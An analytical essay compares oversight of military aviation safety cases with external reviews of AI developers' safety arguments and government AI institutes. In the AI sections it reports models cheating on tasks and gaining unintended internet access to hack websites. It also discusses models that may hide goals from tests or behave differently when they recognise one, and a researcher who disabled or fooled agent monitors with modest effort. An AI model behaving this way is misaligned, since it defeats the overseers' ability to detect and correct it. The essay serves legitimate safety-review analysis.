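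Haddon-Cave named and criticised ten people, including two heads of the logistics organisation who served from 1999 to 2004. If the system was already failing when these two heads arrived, they deserve less of the blame for its general condition. *Formal notifications of systemic airworthiness failings*, another page critical of the review, complains that those named had no right of reply. Haddon-Cave had interviewed Baber, but an interview is not a chance to answer the published findings.

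An earlier starting date is a much weaker excuse for those who handled the safety case. The reports were available in 2004, and the people who signed for them could have read them regardless of what happened in 1987.

### The Military Aviation Authority

The ministry accepted 80 of Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations, according to his December statement, *Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009). The most important led to the Military Aviation Authority, which opened on 1 April 2010 under an air marshal. It writes the airworthiness rules for all three services and audits whether they comply.

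The ministry did not give the new authority every power that Haddon-Cave wanted. It left release to service, the formal decision that an aircraft may fly within stated limits, with the individual services. Blackburn, in *Ministers should always be ultimately accountable*, quotes the defence secretary telling Parliament that the authority would provide assurance but would not carry out release to service directly. The authority therefore cannot keep a system out of use by withholding its acceptance, as the offshore regulator can. It can order flying to stop, but only after it finds a problem.

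The ministry also agreed only in principle that the authority should have ring-fenced money and staff. Instead, the authority's head would manage within an allocated budget and bid for changes in the usual way. In 2012 an outside panel, the MAA External Audit Panel, examined the results in *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations*. It found that those responsible for air safety in the services recognised the authority's independence, and that the authority's audits were becoming more mature. But the authority had never been fully staffed, and other work had kept it from making full use of the incident reports it received.

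Most of the authority's staff worked at Abbey Wood in Bristol, which is also the headquarters of the ministry's equipment organisation. Haddon-Cave had wanted the authority on a site entirely separate from the organisations it regulated, to reinforce its independence. Sharing a site makes it easier to talk to engineers, but it could also produce the kind of comfortable relationship that Borthwick found at Montara.

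Haddon-Cave also wanted to change who wrote safety cases. He complained that outside consultants worked in back offices, sometimes without having seen the aircraft, and produced long documents partly to justify their invoices. The first Nimrod safety case cost £400,000, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. Human Factors 101 reports that consultancy fees for a second came to more than £3 million.

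He recommended shorter documents, written in-house, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", so that authors would set out how they controlled the risks instead of assuming that the aircraft was safe. The new name did not catch on, and the Military Aviation Authority's manual, *MASSC Issue 3*, still calls them safety cases.

This proposal could have left the regulator reviewing its own work, because Haddon-Cave wanted it to own the risk case for each aircraft and wanted "the Regulator/Services" to draw the case up. It makes more sense to bring the work into the services, which know how they use the aircraft, but someone else still needs to check it.

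### Specialists and assurance since then

The Military Aviation Authority is now part of the Defence Safety Authority (DSA), which regulates safety across the armed forces and reports to the defence secretary each year. In the *DSA annual assurance report April 2022 to March 2023* (2023), the DSA's head named shortages of suitably qualified and experienced people as one of the two greatest concerns, along with weak governance of safety and environmental protection.

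The shortage remained three years later, when the Defence Safety Authority's *DSA Annual Assurance Report* (2026), published in August, called it the most significant and persistent constraint on improvement. It affects the people who check safety as well as those who do the work, and in several cases the loss of key specialists has made a defence organisation's internal checks "untenable". Organisations without these people are also less able to challenge their suppliers, and not challenging suppliers was one of the Nimrod project team's main failings. The report warns that such conditions let compliance continue "on paper, but not in reality".

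The authority rates its confidence in each organisation's safety management as unsatisfactory, limited, moderate or substantial. It rated five of the eight organisations in its summary as limited and three as moderate. The RAF's Air Command was rated moderate, but the authority warned that a shortage of engineers there could lower its rating.

The authority reports that safety cases have improved for naval aviation, but at the ministry's science laboratory they remain the weakest part of safety management, with some arguments out of date or poorly supported. The laboratory uses contracted independent auditors for its maritime work, which the authority still rates as limited. A low rating may well result from honest auditing, so this one doesn't mean the auditors are doing a bad job.

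New technology is adding to the workload. Small drones have brought many organisations under aviation rules for the first time. These organisations often have little experience of checking their own safety, so regulators have to do more of the work. Some parts of defence have accepted new equipment that does not comply with the law, leaving others to deal with the shortcomings once it is in use.

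The Defence Safety Authority began the year with 35 enforcement actions open, added 20 and closed 11, so it ended with 44. It attributes part of the backlog to the time it takes to fund and carry out repairs to fuel and gas installations. It also saw little collective response from the ministry's senior safety committee to its previous annual report. The Military Aviation Authority got a faster result at one RAF unit by issuing a notice that halted all crewed flying.

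## How AI developers' safety arguments have been reviewed so far

Outsiders have published reviews of AI developers' safety arguments but, unlike the Military Aviation Authority, they cannot halt a system by issuing a notice. Most of their reviews concern Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR, an American non-profit that measures what AI models can do, wrote three of them.

### A checklist and one interview

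In October 2025 Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The company wrote *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) as practice for duties it might later have under its own safety policy. It concluded that the risk from two models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic claimed that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks and could not reliably hide what it was doing during them. It also thought the model unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

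A small team at METR began the official review on 20 August, when it received a draft, and finished ten weeks later with METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). The team read the full text, including the passages Anthropic planned to redact, and saw sample data from Anthropic's tests of the model's behaviour. It also read a draft review by Anthropic's staff, the kind of source that Dallas recommends to ONR's inspectors.

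METR then asked Anthropic to complete an assurance checklist of assumptions that METR wanted to rely on. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each one and briefly explain its answer. One assumption was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce its dangerous abilities during tests. Another was that Anthropic had shared everything researchers would consider essential for judging how dangerous the model could be. METR also asked Anthropic to let its own employees read the answers.

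To cover any feature it did not know to ask about, METR could ask Anthropic to state that no such feature existed. A company willing to leave an awkward fact out of a report may hesitate to deny it in writing.

The answers were still assurances, and METR could not publish them. An ONR inspector would have to ask for documentary evidence to support any central answer. METR instead tried to check the answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. Anthropic called for volunteers who knew the subject and let METR contact them and other employees privately, but METR had managed only one interview by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies. If one in ten knowledgeable employees could have contradicted an answer, interviewing one of the knowledgeable employees at random would have had a 10 per cent chance of revealing this, and interviewing ten would have had a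 65 per cent chance.

METR learned more by asking Anthropic for details. Models of this kind write out their reasoning before they act, and Anthropic's argument relied partly on people and software reading that reasoning. If training penalises reasoning that mentions misconduct, a model may learn not to mention it, much as technicians may stop recording faults if their manager punishes them for doing so. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the written reasoning. After METR's request, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

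The first answer was probably an honest mistake, since Anthropic found the error itself. But many reviewers would have accepted it, because it was a statement of fact from the organisation that had trained the model. By Dallas's reasoning, a weakness found in a small sample is unlikely to be isolated, so the mistake was also a reason to question the other answers more closely. METR asked for more detail on five matters, including whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. Anthropic said it had received no reports of non-compliance related to sabotage.

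METR could not check everything it received. Anthropic's argument that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model relied partly on estimates of "effective compute", the amount of computing it would take to reach the same performance with a fixed set of methods. Anthropic explained how it had made the estimates, but METR could not directly verify them and had to trust that they were right. Anthropic also left the figures out of the public version, so the public has to rely on METR's statement that they exist and support the argument.

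METR agreed that the risk was very low. An earlier draft of its review had listed 17 minor issues and six significant ones, meaning those that cast real doubt on a claim without affecting the main conclusion. The published review lists nine minor issues and three significant ones. Some of these were new, so the two sides resolved more issues than the drop in numbers suggests. Two of the significant issues concern whether Anthropic's tests would have exposed a model that concealed its motives, or one that behaved well because it could tell it was in a test. The third is that Anthropic had not explained how hard it would be for a model to sabotage safety research or poison training data at the company.

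### Opus 4.6 in three weeks

By early 2026 Anthropic could no longer easily show that its models were too weak to be dangerous. Anthropic (2026) wrote in its policy log that showing that its models were below one of its thresholds for automated research was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It had therefore promised a sabotage report for every new model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and it published the report for Opus 4.6 on 10 February.

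METR's official review started the next day. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the team sent Anthropic a draft of its findings on 25 February, received a revised report on 3 March and submitted its updated review a day later. In those three weeks METR asked for clarification or more information on more than two dozen points, some of which took several exchanges. The review could not affect the decision to release the model, because people outside Anthropic were already using it.

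METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it was less satisfied with the argument. One of its two major disagreements with Anthropic was over the tests meant to show that Opus 4.6 had no dangerous goals. METR thought the model might recognise artificial scenarios and behave differently in them. It rated itself "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the tests.

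METR had its own evidence on this point from testing Opus 4.6 for other purposes. It had found 19 runs in which the model cheated on its tasks, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although it had not set up or checked the two sets of runs in the same way. Cheating on a programming task is much less serious than sabotage, but METR reasoned that if Anthropic's tests had missed it, they might also have missed something worse. A reviewer who had read only the report would have had much less reason to doubt the tests.

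The other disagreement was about the limits of the model's abilities, where Anthropic relied mainly on a small survey of its staff.

Anthropic's private answers eased some of METR's concerns and raised another. Anthropic had scanned its training tasks for any that rewarded a model for seeking power, and METR at first considered the information about the scan significantly inadequate. Anthropic then disclosed that the scan had failed on 4 per cent of the tasks and that people had done a basic check of those. METR downgraded the issue to a minor one. Anthropic also admitted that flaws in one experiment's method had probably made the model look better at covert tasks than it was. This left METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained undetected errors.

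After Anthropic revised its report, METR dropped two significant issues, six minor ones and one that private correspondence had already resolved. It published reviews of both versions, and its summary recommends that readers use the review of the version it originally received (METR, 2026). ONR's ratings likewise apply to the case as first submitted.

METR added that it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. This is reasonable evidence about the model's abilities, since many users would have tried to push it to its limits. Like the Nimrod's long record of safe flying, it is much weaker evidence about rare failures. A reviewer who had to decide before release would not have this evidence.

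### Sixteen employees

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined the staff survey more closely. Anthropic had published a broader risk report in February 2026, arguing in one section that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. The model had reached the top scores on most of Anthropic's tests of this ability, so the tests could no longer show that the model lacked it, and the company relied mainly on the opinions of 16 employees.

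The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, with modest improvements to its tools. Eleven of the 16 participants chose the lowest available answer, "Unlikely". Three said it was likely, and two said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five and later reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

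In its March review, METR incorrectly wrote that all five changed their answers after the follow-up. It then learned from Anthropic that one of them had never directly answered the question. Anthropic had counted this person as a "no" because they were "clearly answering something different". METR had therefore repeated an error, which it could correct in its next review only because Anthropic told it more.

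Even 16 clear answers would have been weak evidence. The lowest answer option covered every probability below 50 per cent, so an employee who thought there was a 40 per cent chance would have given the same answer as one who thought it impossible. Contacting only the employees who gave worrying answers also skews the result, because others may have misread the question and answered "unlikely" by mistake. METR had no particular reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five to change their minds, though it saw only summaries of the conversations.

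METR also objected to the survey's wording. Employees read that the survey was a main input to deciding whether the model had crossed a threshold, and one table covered capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR also doubted, because of its own research on programmers, that people can judge well how much AI affects their work.

The argument itself also had gaps. Anthropic had ruled out full automation, but METR pointed out that AI could speed up research dramatically while people still chose its direction. Under Anthropic's own policy, a dramatic acceleration of AI progress counts as crossing the threshold, which supports METR's objection. Anthropic also assumed that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields, such as weapons research. METR thought this was likely but told readers that it had not investigated the assumption in depth, because it lacked expertise in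 fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Nobody else investigated it as part of this review.

The review took about seven weeks, from 6 March to 27 April. METR agreed that the risk was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate. In its summary of the original review, METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion had it relied on that evidence alone. It was persuaded by its own tests and by months of public use in which nobody credibly reported that the model had automated a field of research.

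METR could only publish its opinion and suggest improvements, such as letting employees answer with any percentage, whereas an offshore regulator that reached the same view of a platform's safety case should send it back. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report to say that one respondent never answered directly, and to add the word "modest" to its description of the tool improvements in the question.

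### The DeepMind case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes a review with far less access. Barrett and colleagues each worked about one day a week for three months. DeepMind clarified what the main claim meant before the review started and could comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise, the reviewers worked from published documents.

The safety case concerns Gemini 2.5 Pro and "scheming", in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. DeepMind argued that a model could cause severe harm this way only if it were as stealthy as the most skilled humans and had a basic understanding of its own situation. DeepMind then used tests to argue that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities.

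The reviewers had to reconstruct much of what an offshore regulator would expect to receive. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers defined it as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They had no description of the system and could not tell whether the case covered only the language model or also the tools and memory attached to it. The case was for "internal deployment", which might mean use by a few research teams or by all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products such as Search and Android. The reviewers also had to work out how the model might cause harm and, from that, how rigorous the argument needed to be.

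The reviewers' objections to the evidence were narrower. DeepMind had claimed that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and said it supported this with threat modelling and examples. The reviewers found only a short analogy with human employees. They judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini lacked expert stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that the model would lack it in real use. They also wanted evidence about DeepMind as an organisation, such as how it developed and controlled its models, because product testing alone is not enough in aviation or nuclear power.

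Some of their criticism depends on how they filled the gaps. Besides the CrowdStrike outage, they cited Knight Capital, a trading firm whose faulty software sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes in 2012. The firm lost more than $460 million, less than half of what their own definition requires. The CrowdStrike outage does meet the definition, with losses of perhaps $2 billion in Britain alone. But DeepMind had elsewhere described severe harm as significant harm to humanity, and it could reasonably reply that a day of crashed computers falls short of that. A definition from DeepMind would have settled in advance which examples counted.

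The reviewers also could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had published it as research. They said they had applied the stricter standard, which suits a deployment decision. If the case was only research, several of their complaints are about things it was never meant to contain. They praised DeepMind for setting out its argument unusually clearly and for publishing it, which made their review possible.

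Barrett and colleagues wrote that, with closer contact, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing material. That would have saved them a good deal of work, but rebuilding the analysis made them form their own expectations.

### Reports on newer models

Anthropic published its next full risk report in August 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company raised its estimate of the risk that misaligned models pose in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The report also covered an internal model more capable than any Anthropic had released. Outsiders cannot test such a model unless Anthropic lets them, and they have no record of public use to rely on instead.

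Since 29 April, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, has been able to request an external review of a risk report and approve the reviewers. *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, notes that the trust did not request one for the August report. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says the company generally aims to have independent parties review risk reports. It also lists review by a "credible, candid and disinterested" outsider among the company's plans for models that can automate or dramatically accelerate research.

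Mowshowitz read the 186-page report without special access and disputed several of its claims. Anthropic argued that it would probably notice if its models were seriously misbehaving. He replied that in one of its tests, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only through a retrospective review that it began because of events at OpenAI. He agreed that the risk was low for now but thought Anthropic's list of eight ways a model could cause catastrophe was too narrow to rule out others.

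The report also includes an official review by Claude. According to Mowshowitz, Claude shared his concern that if a company knows what it will measure, it may end up training its models to do well on that measurement. The criticism seems sound, but Claude is a poor choice of independent assessor for a report on whether models like it can be trusted.

In September an outside group examined Anthropic's finding that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1, could not replace the rare specialists needed to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees, on the public evidence, that the model probably could not replace them. But the finding depended heavily on the judgement of possibly fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. The reviewers also estimated that human participants in one automated test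 had two to ten times the model's resources, so the test may have understated the model's abilities.

They were most concerned that Anthropic had disclosed no outside check of this finding, although it had given outsiders a near-final version of the model to assess other risks. They recommended giving an assessor all the non-public data behind the finding and letting them ask questions. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation with the knowledge of biology that METR lacked, had described having this kind of access when it reviewed a recent Anthropic risk report.

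### What the reviews changed

The table compares the five reviews for which the reviewers' access and findings are clear. METR does not give the size of its teams or the hours they worked, so its effort is hard to compare with the four person-months the DeepMind review took.

| Review | People and time | Access | Main finding | Developer's role before publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR on the pilot sabotage report | Small team, ten weeks | Unredacted report, internal review, checklist, one interview | Risk very low; three significant issues remained | Checked for confidential material |
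| METR on the Opus 4.6 sabotage report | Small team, three weeks | Unredacted report, internal review, answers to more than two dozen queries | Risk very low, but several supporting claims weak | Could request redactions or veto publication |
| METR on automated research | Small team, seven weeks | Survey questions, internal review, summaries of follow-ups | Risk very low, but the report's evidence inadequate | Could request redactions or veto publication |
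| Barrett and colleagues on DeepMind's scheming case | Six people, four person-months | Published documents and one clarification | Important gaps in scope, argument and evidence | Could comment on a draft |
| *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* | Not stated | Public evidence only | Threshold probably not crossed, but the checks too shallow for stronger models | None stated |

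Most of the visible changes were to documents. Anthropic corrected its account of training, disclosed more about what it had redacted and clarified arguments. HSE's early notes on offshore cases also led mostly to clarification or more information, but some led to changes to the platforms. In the AI reviews, the closest thing to an engineering change came after the pilot review. METR advised Anthropic to avoid unnecessary training pressure on its models' reasoning, and Anthropic suggested steps in that direction for future models.

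None of the reviews overturned a developer's main conclusion. Anthropic may have been right each time, and METR had independent grounds for agreeing with it. But much of the information that reassured METR came from Anthropic and METR could not verify it, so the reviews are weaker evidence than they look. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, similarly says that the risk reports still largely rely on self-reporting.

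Anthropic's power to block publication is another reason for caution. METR agreed to this veto for both of its 2026 reviews and attributed the arrangement to the process still being a pilot. If a developer can suppress unfavourable reviews, the published ones will be more favourable than the full set. METR reduced this danger by getting permission to say publicly, throughout each review, that it was taking place, so a missing review would have been noticeable. Anthropic did not use the veto, and the only change it obtained was vaguer wording on one minor issue about how Opus 4.6 differed from its predecessor. But outsiders cannot tell whether the possibility of a veto made METR write more cautiously.

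During the same period, METR worked on different terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it examine the risks from AI agents that they use internally. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control, according to an archived announcement by METR (2026). Anthropic accepted these terms while it held a veto over the Opus 4.6 review, so it did not need a veto to protect its secrets. METR also wrote its own assessment instead of reviewing the companies' arguments. This lets it look for risks that a developer has left out, but somebody else then has to review METR's reasoning.

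Under its written terms, SecureBio lets developers identify confidential business information in a draft, but they may not use redaction to hide poor results. If SecureBio redacts anything, it tells readers whether the redaction materially affects its conclusions. It accepts payment from some companies to cover its costs, discloses this and refuses any funding that depends on what it finds. Such rules help most when a reviewer is willing to turn down work. A developer that dislikes the rules can look for a less strict assessor, as the Ministry of Defence could have done if QinetiQ had insisted on reading the Nimrod reports.

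Better terms would not let a reviewer see how the developer operates. Anthropic disclosed in its August report that filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon had not run on its human feedback platforms, where paid workers converse with models to help train them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that this lasted from May 2025 to April 2026, and that roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges in that time. Anthropic published its February risk report during this period. METR did not review that report's sections on biological weapons, and testing the filters on the public service would not have revealed the gap. A reviewer could have found it by asking for a list of every way to reach the models and checking whether the filters were running on each one.

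## What AI institutes have to work with

A private reviewer can only ask a developer for a list of every way to access its models, but a government can give a public body the right to demand one. By late 2026, the European Union had given a public body this right, but Britain and the United States had not. Britain's institute probably has the staff best able to use such a list.

### Staff, money and pay

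The British government set up the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in November 2023. It has roughly 100 employees, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report. UK AISI says on its website that it has more than 100 technical staff, plus staff in policy and operations.

Its American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until President Trump told federal agencies in September 2026 to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Star reports that the center will receive about $10 million this year. IFP, a Washington think tank, puts the center's operating budget at $15 million and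 considers that too small for the center's duties.

The British institute has £360 million (about $480 million) in government funding, which covers several years. Even if the money had to last ten years, the institute would have three to five times as much a year as the American centre.

The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, had more than 125 staff in 2025, according to the Commission. Only some of them work on the most capable models, because the office also promotes the use of AI and oversees rules for ordinary products. That year the Commission also offered contracts worth about €9 million for outside help with testing.

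UK AISI pays up to £145,000 below senior level, nearly twice the top of the range HSE advertised for an offshore inspector, but it cannot match what AI companies pay. Many of its staff turned down packages worth millions of dollars. Some call the job a "tour of duty" and will eventually leave, so the institute will keep losing experience. New recruits from the companies, however, bring recent knowledge of how developers work, which an institute cannot easily get from documents.

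| | UK AI Security Institute | US centre at NIST | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 100+ technical | No headcount on its own page | 125+ in 2025, across all its work |
| Money | £360 million over several years | $10–15 million a year | Commission budget, plus about €9 million for testing help |
| Pay | Up to £145,000 below senior level | Federal scales | EU scales |
| Time before release | Whatever the developer agrees to | Voluntary 30-day window | None guaranteed |
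| Access to the model | By agreement | By agreement | Can demand it for an evaluation |
| Internal documents | By agreement, with nothing on training | By agreement | Receives model reports and can demand more |
| Power to stop a release | None | None | Can restrict or withdraw a model in the EU |

### Testing by agreement

UK AISI mainly attacks models to see what they will do. Its red team, which simulates misuse, got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. The institute tells companies what it finds so they can fix it. The Star reports that it has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested.

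Developers choose what to show UK AISI. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April 2026, the institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access, and it published its findings six days after the announcement. But developers do not tell the institute how they train their models, so it could not have checked Anthropic's statement that training had put negligible pressure on a model's written reasoning. Anthropic corrected that statement after METR asked for details.

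The American centre also works by agreement. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its partners, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* and CIO Dive. The agreements cover testing before and after release. A presidential order in June created a voluntary 30-day review window. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch.

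NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists conflicting duties for the centre. It must evaluate American models for dangers such as help with chemical weapons, but also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. Britain's energy department had a similar double role until Piper Alpha.

The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing AI models in August but had still not published it in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). It would not say who had seen the framework or when companies would use it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). Outsiders cannot use an unpublished framework to judge whether a developer has done enough, though it can still guide the people who have it.

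On 29 September, six AI companies signed an accord with the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an external auditor, and an independent board committee that receives all their reports. This resembles the offshore system of assurance and verification, but it has no regulator. The auditor's report does not have to go to anyone in government, and the accord creates no new legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves.

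### Bills in Washington and London

Congress has considered stronger measures. A draft House bill in June would have required audits of the leading developers twice a year and frozen state laws on AI development for three years (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours, and a safety group told Roll Call that the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

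Senate negotiators went further in September with a draft that would have let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). That would have given an American reviewer something close to the offshore regulator's power to withhold acceptance. By the end of the month, the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). A Republican objection then blocked a separate safety bill from Senator Mark Warner, who promised to keep pushing it (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

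California's 2025 Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework. They must also send the state's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Developers do not need the office's approval before proceeding.

Britain has no comparable law. The Labour government elected in 2024 promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models but has not introduced a bill. UK AISI has no regulatory power, as The Star notes.

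### What developers must submit in the European Union

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models that pose "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. These developers must evaluate the models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act does not say in detail how to do this, but a code of practice published in July 2025 gives developers one way to show that they comply. Those that do not sign it must show compliance some other way. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

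Under that chapter, a developer sends the AI Office two main documents. The first is a framework that sets out how it will assess and control risk across all its models. The second is a model report for each new model, which comes close to being a safety case. It must contain:

- a description of the model, including how the developer trained it and how it expects people to use it
- a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, with the safety margins
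- the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold
- the results of the developer's tests, and any reports by outside evaluators

The developer must also supply at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more if the office asks. Random selection keeps the developer from sending only favourable examples, a risk that also concerns ONR. But even if all five samples are clean, up to about 45 per cent of the rest could show a problem, by the same calculation as for four plant records.

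The report is due by the time the model goes on sale. A developer acting in good faith may send the full version up to 15 working days later if it supplies the main justification on time. The office therefore has no guaranteed time to read the argument before the public can use the model. British chemical plants in the 1980s similarly did not need anyone's acceptance.

The office's legal powers are much greater than those of the other two bodies. The Commission can demand documents, require access to a model for testing, and order its developer to restrict or withdraw it in the EU. It can fine a developer, including for giving misleading answers, up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit would be €600 million, whereas the maximum fine at Montara equalled the cost of about 16 minutes of rig time.

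The Act gave the Commission these powers over general-purpose models only from 2 August 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how it will use them. The office routinely receives argued safety documents, while the British and American bodies do so only if a developer chooses to share them. None of the three seems to have published a review of such a document. UK AISI publishes test results, and the American centre has published assessments of models such as GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. These are valuable, but they do not show whether a developer's argument holds.

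### What a reviewing body would need

In 2024, Buhl and colleagues set out what a body would need to review AI safety cases well: expertise in both advanced AI and risk assessment, enough staff to review cases in depth, powers to gather information, access to the models, and secure storage for the documents. They thought a government would probably have to pay more than usual to attract people from industry. They also wanted checks on the reviewer, such as appeals or regular audits.

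Governments have since put most of these things in place, but no single government has them all. Britain has the technical staff and the higher pay but lacks the legal powers. The EU has the powers and receives the documents, but has to recruit engineers on its ordinary pay scales. The United States has most of the developers and agreements with five of them, but only a small budget. A body that combined these strengths would meet most of the requirements on the list. Cooperation between governments could achieve part of this, though a developer that shares secrets with one government has not agreed to share them with another.

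Expertise in risk assessment may be the hardest item to judge from outside. The rare skill of getting an anthrax recipe out of a chatbot in an afternoon is different from the skill of finding what a 186-page argument leaves out. ONR's inspectors learn the latter from guidance and by reviewing cases alongside experienced colleagues. No AI institute has a comparable public record of reviewing cases.

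Buhl and colleagues suggested that a provisional body could start by advising developers on their safety cases, and receive the power to decide on them only once it had practice. Until then, they warned, decision-makers should be wary of relying too much on safety cases. Starting with advice seems sensible, since HSE spent the first years of the offshore regime learning what to query. But the provisional stage could become permanent, because a developer used to free advice has little reason to support a law that lets its adviser reject its safety cases.

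### METR's access to four companies

METR's frontier risk report shows how much a reviewer can get without legal power. From 16 February to 16 March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. The companies also answered questions about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR concluded that these models could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", meaning AI agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it hard to shut down.

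METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the company then approved which non-public information METR could disclose. The companies could not veto the public report, but they received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor corrections in response.

The terms still gave the companies a good deal of protection. Any company could leave before approving the use of its information, without METR telling anyone. If a fifth company had joined and then left after seeing a draft it disliked, the public would have read the same report about the other four. Companies could also remove or anonymise details, and METR mentioned this only where it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR wrote that the report lost some interesting supporting details this way.

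METR also said that it needs good relations with the companies, so it objected to relatively few redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to the result. One reader commented beneath the report that the evaluator "needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". An inspector with legal powers might well have left out the same claims, but would not have had to wonder whether including them would lead the company to refuse the regulator access the next year.

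Consent also produced a test that a legal demand might not have. At the suggestion of an Anthropic employee, a METR researcher spent weeks inside the company testing the software that monitors its AI agents. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the researcher acted as a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and planning, as they could for a model that reasons in writing. A document review could not have replaced this test, which was much like setting off a gas detector on a platform to see whether the dampers close.

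Some of METR's evidence still consisted of unsupported statements from the companies. For example, METR's argument that monitoring would work relied partly on the companies' statement that they had not deliberately trained their models' reasoning to look readable.

### Where the comparison with older industries holds

AI reviewers have one clear advantage over the early offshore regulator because they deal with few companies. HSE received 216 safety cases in its first wave. Suppose five AI developers each release four important models a year, and each safety case takes the 150 person-days that HSE quotes for its most novel vessel. Reviewing all 20 would take 3,000 person-days a year, or about 14 full-time staff. UK AISI has at least seven times that many technical staff, though most of them have other work. The shortage of reviewers is therefore a smaller obstacle for AI than it was for Steinzor's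 3,500 American oil installations. Buhl and colleagues also expected the small number of developers to make review faster and more thorough, but doubted whether the number would stay small.

An institute can also test the product itself. HSE cannot check an operator's explosion model by setting off an explosion on a real platform, but UK AISI can put thousands of automated questions to a chatbot. It recently had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a skilled person about 20 hours. A reviewer who can measure an ability directly depends less on the developer's account of it. Because UK AISI tests several companies' models, it can also recognise a weakness it has seen in another company's model, as HSE could after reading every company's safety cases.

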